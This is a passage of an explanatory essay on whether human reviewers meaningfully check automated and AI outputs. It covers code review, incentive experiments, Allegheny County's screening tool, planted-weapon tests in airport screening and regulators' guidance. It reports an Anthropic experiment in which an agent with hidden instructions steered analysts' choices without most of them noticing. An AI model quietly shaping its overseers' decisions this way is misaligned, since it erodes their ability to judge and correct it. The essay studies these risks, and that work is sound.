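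Orosz cites studies in which AI coding tools briefly sped up development, followed by a significant rise in technical debt, meaning code that works for now but is hard to maintain. A reviewer who checks only whether a change works today would probably approve such code, because its problems appear later.

### Output targets and checking

Orosz reports that engineers at Uber who used AI agents at least 20 days a month submitted 52% more pull requests than those who used AI less. If a whole team increased its output by that much, and each change also needed 11.8% more rounds of review, the team's reviewers would have about 70% more rounds to complete. Uber's heaviest AI users may already have been unusually productive, so other teams might see a smaller increase.

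Three Amazon engineers described this kind of pressure to the *New York Times* in 2025, well before the outages. They said managers had raised output goals and shortened deadlines while pushing them to use AI. One said his team had shrunk by about half but still had to produce as much code, according to Futurism. These are only three accounts from a company with thousands of software engineers.

Companies also measure how much engineers use AI. An engineering manager at Meta told Orosz that performance reviews now consider how many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) each engineer uses. High use isn't enough to earn a good review, but an engineer with little impact and low token use looks especially bad. At Amazon, some employees reportedly gave AI agents meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard, which the company shut down in May 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon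 warns against tokenmaxxing*).

In an October 2026 memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) called token use, AI adoption and counts of "code changes and reviews" deeply flawed metrics and warned against turning them into targets. He also told engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, this is "a finding, not a failing." But he said the metrics correlate well with the results Amazon wants and encouraged managers to keep using them carefully.

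Counting reviews has the same flaw as the productivity dashboard for Cigna's doctors, because a reviewer gets more credit for ten quick approvals than for spending an hour finding one serious bug. But a software company may at least notice a missed bug later, when something breaks.

The programmer who submits the code may not have to check it either. Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, complained about "slop grenades," AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. If an engineer saves two hours by submitting careless AI-written code and a colleague spends three hours fixing it, the company loses an hour, but the first engineer's productivity figures improve.

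### Can automated tests replace reviewers?

A company could reasonably decide that rushed code review isn't worth keeping. Suppose a program has 100 bugs. Automated tests catch 60 of them, and a rushed reviewer catches 15% of the remaining 40, so 34 reach customers. If the company drops the review and uses the time to write better tests that catch 70, 30 reach customers.

Some automated methods look for problems that a person would be very unlikely to notice. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an AWS technique that combines AI with mathematical reasoning to catch "one-in-a-million bugs." Amazon is describing its own product, but it's easy to believe that software can check rare combinations of events better than someone reading code for ten minutes.

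Human review also has a mixed record. In July 2026 Microsoft released a fix for the servers in front of Microsoft 365, its online office software. The fix contained a bug that was in use for over three months and then contributed to a major outage in November. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, says that people had designed, reviewed and tested the systems behind that month's outages in the traditional way. Woodruff therefore worries about weakening the process further, though the outages could equally be a reason to rely less on human review.

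Tests have a different weakness because they mostly check for problems somebody thought of. An AI that writes both the code and its tests may misunderstand the task the same way in both. The argument for automation is also weaker for Meta's risk assessments than for code. A test can show that a new messaging feature delivers every message, but a person should decide whether to let strangers use it to contact 13-year-olds.

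The companies that build these tools rely on them heavily. Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Orosz, but that figure does not measure how much of the code a person reads. In its October memo, Amazon calls for engineers to combine AI with "human judgment and domain expertise," but does not specify how much checking this requires.

In March 2026, Orosz complained publicly about a bug on Anthropic's website. If a customer started typing a question while the page was loading, the page erased the first few words. The bug appeared on every visit, and Anthropic fixed it within three days of the complaint. A simple automated test or an employee who opened the site and started typing could have caught it.

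## Experiments on what reviewers are rewarded for

A Cigna doctor who accepted a nurse's recommendation within seconds may have been protecting a productivity score, or may simply have trusted the nurse. Company records rarely show which. Experimenters can distinguish the two by removing the penalties for disagreeing, or changing what they pay people for, and seeing whether people still agree.

### Deferring without being pushed

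Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can cause two kinds of error. Psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both in 1999 with a simple flight simulation in which some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. Some participants with the aid missed problems that it did not report (errors of omission), and some followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). Participants without the aid monitored the instruments better.

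Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. In another study, researchers altered the listing prices they showed to real estate agents and students. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed the students, but unlike the students, who admitted it, the agents largely denied being influenced.

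Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, tested the assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the test, and the full paper is *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. The researchers asked 50 professional analysts to work with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. The analysts had to estimate how much a fictional farm cooperative's advice program raised productivity, and then recommend whether to expand or end the program.

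During the experiment, participants faced four choices that each had two defensible answers, such as how to measure productivity. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other answer, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick.

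The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, but they would have matched the coin flip half the time even if the agent had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative, which is a better measure of its influence. This suggests that the coin flip determined about seven in ten choices.

Of the analysts who had taken a side before the agent disagreed, 60% switched. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

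The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who checked only whether the recommendation followed from the analysis would have missed most of the agent's influence.

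No employer was penalizing these analysts for disagreeing. Choosing the other option also took little work, since the agent wrote the code. Targets and paperwork therefore can't be the whole explanation for deference, and reviewers might still agree most of the time if their employer abolished both. The mental effort of working out which option was better may still have mattered. For 39% of the choices, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

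The trial may exaggerate what happens in an ordinary office. The researchers told the agent to take sides, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Both answers were defensible, so accepting the agent's answer wasn't a mistake, and trusting the agent may have been reasonable. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the agent helped analysts avoid many serious flaws.

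Experience and education did not reliably protect analysts from the agent's influence. Even without instructions to take sides, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs, so analysts at many companies could end up favoring the same options.

A Harvard Business School experiment suggests that explanations can increase deference. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. They had 228 people, including 72 experts connected with MIT Solve, screen 48 real entries in a health equity competition. Each screener was randomly assigned two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with a written reason.

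Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a reason, but adding a reason made no difference when the grounds were factual. The reasons were plausible text, not a record of how the model had reached its recommendation. Experts were as easily swayed as other screeners.

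It is less clear whether the screeners made better decisions. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that AI recommendations, with or without reasons, led to better decisions than screening by people alone, though the reasons may have led screeners to reject more of the promising but unconventional entries. But *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which cites a newer version, reports that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions.

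In Medicare's WISeR program, a persuasive AI-written cover sheet could similarly sway a physician on a question of judgment.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Unlike the previous two experiments, *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested different rewards for agreeing with the AI. It first argues that ordinary pay can make deference rational even for a reviewer who knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

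In their model, a reviewer can accept the AI's answer or work out the case independently. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right and *h* the chance that the reviewer would be right. The reviewer gains *g* for a correct decision, loses *l* for a wrong one, and spends effort worth *c* to work out the case. Accepting the AI's answer is then the better choice for the reviewer whenever:

*a* ≥ *h* − *c* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

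Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and working out the case takes effort worth 1.2 pence. That effort is then worth 20 percentage points of accuracy (1.2 ÷ 6), so a reviewer who would be right 80% of the time should accept answers from any AI that is right at least 60% of the time. If the AI is right exactly 60% of the time, accepting its answers adds 20 mistakes per 100 cases compared with the reviewer's own work, even though the reviewer has acted sensibly. A bonus of *c* ÷ *h*, or 1.5 pence, for each correct independent answer would remove the distortion.

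The researchers recruited 180 Americans online and put 60 in each of three groups. Everyone had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. People and the AI were about equally good at classifying ten of the pictures, the AI was better at another ten, and people were better at the remaining ten. Participants saw each picture with the AI's answer and confidence level. They could accept the answer or classify the picture themselves on another screen, which didn't show the AI's answer.

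Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more, but the groups earned it under different rules.

| | Ordinary pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for a correct answer after choosing to solve | None | 3p | 6p, only when the AI's confidence was low |
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
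| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Average number of pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed behavior dramatically. A few pence were enough to cut direct acceptance from about half of the pictures to 13% or 20%.

But much of the apparent independence under the fixed bonus was probably fake. A participant who was 90% sure that the AI was right could expect 2.7 pence for accepting its answer and 5.4 pence for clicking "solve" and entering the same answer. One participant who was fairly sure and agreed with the AI wrote, "then I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment." Some of the matching answers must have come from people who solved the picture themselves. Still, the fixed-bonus group finished more pictures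 than the others and was slightly less accurate than the group on ordinary pay, which isn't what careful thinking would produce.

An employer that paid reviewers for each "independent assessment" could get the same result. The log would show that reviewers had opened the file and recorded their own conclusions, but the agreement rate would still be high because many had copied the software's conclusions.

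The targeted bonus worked better because it paid for effort where a person was more likely to improve on the AI. Even so, the evidence that it improved accuracy is weak. The researchers report the overall gain of one percentage point as highly significant, using a test that gives some participants more weight than others. But the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations, and an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 would need a difference of about 0.36 to reach significance. The gain on pictures where people usually beat the AI was larger, at 0.25, but still below that threshold. The evidence that direct acceptance fell is much stronger, because the drop was well over one standard deviation.

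The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental load. Multiplying accuracy by pictures finished gives about 15.4 correct answers per person under the targeted bonus, 16.3 under ordinary pay, and 17.0 under the fixed bonus. A manager who counted correct answers per hour would choose the fixed bonus, which participants gamed most.

### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

Employers can also make reviewers explain themselves. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their flight simulation again and told some participants they would have to account for their performance. Those who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission.

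A naviHealth coordinator was also accountable for performance, but a large part of performing well was staying close to the software's predictions. That kind of accountability would presumably increase deference to the software. The result from 2000 supports holding reviewers accountable for whether their decisions were right, which an employer can do only if it checks those decisions.

More recent work suggests that asking people to consider others' judgments can also help. Holstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which online workers judged more accurately when researchers paid them and asked them to consider how their peers would respond than when researchers only paid them. They also cite evidence that performance pay improves quality only when trying harder helps. Neither a bonus nor a lecture on accuracy would have done much to improve the decisions of a Cigna doctor who signed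 PxDx denials without the patient's records.

### When the AI usually decides

Better AI can make reviewers less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard, asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the math ability of 44 job applicants. According to the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

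Rewarding reviewers for the errors they catch also becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem. Suppose, for example, that checking a case takes effort worth $1 and that a reviewer who checks will find any error. If one case in 20 is wrong, a bonus of $20 per error makes checking worthwhile. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the bonus has to be $1,000. At that error rate, a reviewer who handles 500 cases a month would find an error about every two months, and might well stop checking before finding one.

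In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans studied whether a worker or an AI should have the final say. In their model, the worker has to make an effort to learn which choice is best. If the AI often makes the decision anyway, that effort is often wasted, so the worker tries less hard.

A hypothetical office receives 100 applications, and the AI can score 80 of them with 85% accuracy. A worker has to decide the other 20 because their records are incomplete. The worker can investigate an application, for example by calling an employer, but must do so before learning whether the AI can score it. Investigating takes five minutes and raises the worker's accuracy from 64% to 84%. The worker would give up an hour to get a decision right, so those 20 percentage points are worth 12 minutes.

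If the worker has the final say on every application, investigating is clearly worthwhile, and the office gets 84 of 100 decisions right. If the AI decides whenever it can, investigating can affect only one decision in five, so it is worth 2.4 minutes on average and the worker doesn't investigate. The AI then gets 68 of its 80 decisions right and the worker about 13 of 20, for a total of about 81.

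The AI in this office predicts slightly better than even a worker who investigates. Yet the office makes fewer mistakes if the worker has the final say, unless the AI's accuracy exceeds 89%. This doesn't count the worker's time. 100 investigations would take more than eight hours and produce three more correct decisions.

In the model, organizations have a reason to keep human authority that is unrelated to legal cover or public acceptance. The model also implies that an organization may prefer a less reliable AI, because workers who can't rely on the AI will put in more effort.

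However, this works only if the worker has real authority. A reviewer whose overrides rarely take effect has little reason to investigate, even if the job description gives them the final say. Former naviHealth coordinators said the company refused most of the extensions they requested. After a few refusals, a coordinator might reasonably stop gathering evidence for the next request, which would weaken the review further.

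### Timing and workload in a simulated welfare office

A reviewer's judgment may also depend on whether the AI's advice comes first. In 77% of the choices in the Anthropic trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a 2026 simulation, tested timing and workload in decisions about who qualifies for welfare.

This simulation used four open-source language models as reviewers instead of people. The models made 16,070 decisions, while a set of equations tracked how their attention and trust changed. In some runs they saw the algorithm's recommendation immediately, and in others only after forming a provisional view. When they saw the recommendation first, the share of its errors they corrected in routine cases was 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points lower. For example, if a model corrected 60 out of 100 errors when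 it judged first, it would correct between 17 and 43 when it saw the recommendation first.

Making the algorithm more accurate in routine cases also led the models to rely on it more in unusual ones, but only if they saw its advice first. Shifting attention toward harder cases did not reliably help applicants with missing documents or income from gig work.

The paper warns that these results don't estimate how people behave. Language models don't get tired, and the equations for attention reflect the researchers' assumptions about how workload affects a reviewer. The size of the timing effect is therefore weak evidence about real caseworkers, though the comparison would be fairly easy to repeat with people.

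Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even nontechnical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Few could do that and still do their jobs, so they have to choose what to check.

### From pennies to careers

The rewards in these experiments were tiny compared with those at work. If overriding the software 300 times a year raised a reviewer's chance of being fired by five percentage points, and losing the job would cost $60,000, the overrides would carry an expected penalty of $3,000, or $10 each. That is about 250 times the fixed bonus of 3 pence in the picture experiment. If people respond to 3 pence, they will probably respond to $10.

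But that doesn't mean the effect would be 250 times as large. Participants in the picture experiment knew the payment rules exactly and had no professional reputation to protect. A nurse may not know how many overrides are too many, and may accept some risk because a patient could be hurt. Some nurses would resign rather than meet the target, leaving behind colleagues who mind it less, which a five-minute experiment can't measure.

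It also can't show whether reviewers lose their skills after years of relying on software. Catalini and colleagues warn that automating routine work removes the practice that turns junior staff into experts who can check that work.

Professional liability is harder to imitate in a laboratory, and it could make reviewers either more or less careful. A doctor who fears a lawsuit over a wrongly denied treatment has a reason to read the file, but one who expects few patients to challenge denials has much less. A doctor who thinks a court will treat the software's recommendation as the normal standard may feel safer following it even when it is wrong. Albright's study of Kentucky bail decisions offers some evidence from real careers that judges became more lenient when a recommendation could shield them from blame.

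The researchers could pay for correct answers because they knew what was in every picture, but an insurer usually doesn't know whether a denial was wrong, especially if the patient never appeals. Holstein and colleagues suggest that their targeted bonus might suit medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where employers keep records of decisions and can often see the results later. They expect more difficulty where quality is subjective, outcomes take a long time to appear, or employees receive a fixed salary.

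The experiments are therefore good evidence that rewards affect whether people accept a machine's answer, but they are little help in estimating the effect of a particular target. An employer could measure that effect by dropping the target for a randomly chosen half of its reviewers for three months and having independent experts judge a sample of everyone's decisions. If both halves agreed with the software equally often and made the same mistakes, the target probably wasn't the main problem.

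## Reviews designed to catch errors

Researchers can show people wrong answers on purpose and count how many they catch. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault created a similar test by showing wrong answers to workers at a child abuse hotline.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

When someone calls the hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, software that searches public records on the family, including criminal history and past child welfare cases. It produces a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county will later remove a child from the home or receive another report.

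If any child's removal score was 18 or higher, the software labeled the call a "mandatory screen-in," but a screener could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

For a time, the software wrongly read some facts about families as zero, so a child's earlier contact with the county could disappear from the calculation. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were much too low and others too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions through December 2017. They left out calls the county had to investigate by law and calls about families it was already investigating.

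| Calls | Share that screeners sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls, both before and after the tool arrived | About 45% |
| Labeled mandatory | 66% |
| Labeled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

The screeners paid attention to the software but didn't always follow it. If they had followed it blindly, the last two rows would be the same. Before the software arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have received a mandatory label, and afterward they investigated 71%.

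The 57% figure looks less impressive, but many of the mislabeled calls probably had correct scores just under the cutoff, so investigating them may have been reasonable. Screeners declined to investigate about a third of all calls labeled mandatory, so supervisors must have approved many overrides. The study doesn't report how many override requests supervisors refused.

The overrides also seem to have been sensible. When the displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, social workers who visited the family opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for other calls in that range.

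The screeners knew what the caller had said and could look up the county's records, which were still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave them a score without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the missing facts or persuaded screeners not to check the records.

This kind of error was fairly easy to catch because the correct facts were in a system the screeners already used. If the county's own records had been wrong, the screeners would have had much less evidence of the error. They were also worse at noticing exaggerated risk, except among the highest scores. They corrected many individual cases but apparently never noticed the fault itself.

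The study can't show which of these conditions mattered most, and it covers only the tool's first 17 months. The researchers asked whether screeners hired later, who had never worked without the score, would do as well.

### Planted weapons in baggage scans

Airports create their test cases deliberately. Very few bags contain a gun or a bomb, and people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. A screener who misses a real weapon may also never find out.

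In a system called threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a weapon to the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to flag the bag, as usual. The machine then reveals that the weapon was fake and records whether the screener caught it:

hit rate = planted weapons caught ÷ planted weapons shown

The airport knows which images contain a fake weapon, so it can count misses, whereas naviHealth measured agreement. A screener who approved every bag would have a hit rate of zero. The airport also has to count false alarms, because a screener could get a hit rate of 100% by flagging every bag.

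In the EU, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. They also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the planted images, and the screeners considered about a third unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay in plain view on a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put it.

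Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% hit rate likely overstates the share of real weapons the screeners would catch. Hit rates are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on planted images also do better on a certification test.

Planted images may also improve performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens full of letters for a T or an O, each of which rarely appeared. In one experiment, students found 68.7% of these rare letters normally and 74.4% when the researchers mixed in extra screens that always contained one, and false alarms stayed rare.

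When all the planted letters were of one kind, students got no better at finding the other kind. An airport that mostly plants guns may do little to help its screeners find explosives. But luggage is more complicated than letters, and an earlier experiment with guns and knives suggests that planted items don't have to match real ones exactly. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that hadn't. The US government restricts access to its own results.

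### The undercover tests of 2015

In 2015, auditors from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to get prohibited items through checkpoints at eight American airports. The results are classified, but The Washington Times (2015) reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, or 96%. Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, told Congress in *TSA* that the auditors had no special training and that the results were consistent across every airport.

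The 88% hit rate came from a European airport and measured only how well people read X-rays, while the American auditors tested the whole checkpoint, so comparing the two results can't show that planted images are worthless. According to Roth (2016), in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA*, the American tests also covered the software in body scanners. He blamed failures of technology and procedure as well as human error, and the public accounts don't show how many of the 67 failures involved someone reading an X-ray.

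Still, success with planted images might not carry over to real weapons. A gun hidden under clothing never appears on the baggage X-ray, so even a screener with a perfect hit rate would miss it. If the gun is in a bag, someone has to search the bag after it is flagged and find the gun. Attackers can also choose a weapon or hiding place that the stored images don't include.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers in the US, wasn't using planted images consistently either. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that the agency had switched them off for long periods on some new machines because of software problems. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent headquarters no results. TSA later improved its reporting, though it told GAO in 2017 that planted images were useful for keeping screeners alert but not for designing their training.

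TSA also seems to have already known about the checkpoint failures. Roth said in Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* that the agency's own undercover tests had shown similar results. He complained that its culture had "resisted oversight" for years, so the tests alone hadn't been enough to make it fix the problem.

### What two regulators recommend

The Allegheny screeners had independent information and the authority to disagree, though nobody had planned to test them. Baggage screeners are regularly tested with known errors. A well-designed review would give reviewers independent information, the authority to disagree, regular tests with known errors, manageable caseloads, and protection when they disagree.

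The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers all five in its guidance, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The guidance recommends training reviewers on examples of the system's failures and cites planted baggage images as a way to keep reviewers alert. It asks for enough time to review each decision but sets no minimum, because some decisions take much longer than others.

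Reviewers also need the relevant facts. The EDPS suggests that they could record their own judgment before seeing the software's if the decision isn't urgent. It is more cautious about showing reviewers explanations for the software's recommendations. In an experiment it cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, and wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate.

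The EDPS warns that reviewers can't really use their authority if they fear the consequences. Polish employment offices, for example, used software from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much help each job seeker should get. Advisors could officially override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their own superiors.

One of the regulator's suggestions could make this problem worse. The regulator says reviewers might have to explain why they rejected the software's output, but doesn't suggest the same for accepting it. The Home Office's rule for its immigration tool is similar. Having reviewers record their own judgment first would avoid this imbalance, since they would do the same work whether they accepted or rejected the output.

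Britain's ICO starts from the legal question of when a decision counts as solely automated. It updated its draft guidance in March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the previous version will stay available until the new one is final. Like the EDPS, the ICO expects reviewers to have the authority to change a decision, as Chambers explains. It has also said that reviewers shouldn't fear a penalty for doing so.

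The two regulators differ more on what makes human involvement meaningful. Chambers summarizes the ICO's standard as "active and genuine human involvement," whereas the EDPS's definition requires involvement that improves the system's decisions. A caseworker who read every file carefully but never caught an error might meet the ICO's standard but would fail the EDPS's.

The EDPS says its paper isn't a legal interpretation. But the ICO's final guidance will play a key role in how the regulator enforces the law, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The law firm advises organizations to check whether their human review is meaningful in practice. They could do this by planting errors.

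### What an audit could measure

Suppose an organization plants 200 errors among its reviewers' ordinary cases and the reviewers catch 150. The detection rate is 150 ÷ 200, or 75%. The approximate 95% interval is:

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) = 0.75 ± 0.06

Reviewers therefore probably catch between 69% and 81% of such errors. If the software makes 1,000 of them a year, reviewers would miss about 190 to 310.

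This interval accounts only for chance. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, like the gun on the purse, the catch rate for real errors could be well below 69%. Estimates for individual reviewers are also much less precise. If ten reviewers each receive 20 planted errors, one who catches 15 has an interval of roughly 56% to 94%, which is too wide to justify disciplining anyone.

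The audit should include correct decisions too. If 2% of the software's decisions are wrong, a reviewer who catches 75% of the errors but also overturns 10% of the correct decisions will fix 15 mistakes in every 1,000 cases and create 98 new ones.

### Why an organization might avoid it

At ten minutes a case and $1 a minute, as in the earlier invented example, reviewing the 200 planted cases would cost $2,000. If an expert paid $2 a minute needs half an hour to create each realistic error, that adds $12,000. The total of $14,000 is 1.4% of the cost of properly reviewing all 100,000 decisions. But if the organization spends $10,000 a year on six-second reviews, creating the test would cost more than the reviews.

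The organization would also have to remove the fake cases before they took effect, and real people would wait a little longer while reviewers worked on the fake ones. The test could do harm in some offices. A false report planted at a child abuse hotline might send a social worker to an innocent family, so the county would have to invent the family or stop the case before the visit.

Errors can also be hard to identify. Whoever plants a gun in a baggage image knows the right answer, but nobody knows on the day of the call which child will later come to harm. Allegheny County could test whether screeners notice a false score, but it couldn't mark every decision right or wrong.

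An organization might avoid the test for a less respectable reason. A bad result would leave a written record, as with the benefits agency imagined earlier, and managers who did nothing about it could no longer say they didn't know.

An organization can also run a test that is too easy. Besides planting images, TSA had staff at each airport arrange undercover tests, using local people to carry the prohibited items. GAO reported that screeners did worse when the agency hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports in 2015. Officials suspected that screeners had been recognizing the local testers. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, staff said it was hard to find people the screeners didn't know.

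This doesn't mean anyone wanted flattering results, since a small airport has few strangers to recruit. TSA had also ordered the comparison. It extended the contractor's work by six months and told its airport directors what the tests had found. Officials said the gap between the two sets of results then narrowed.
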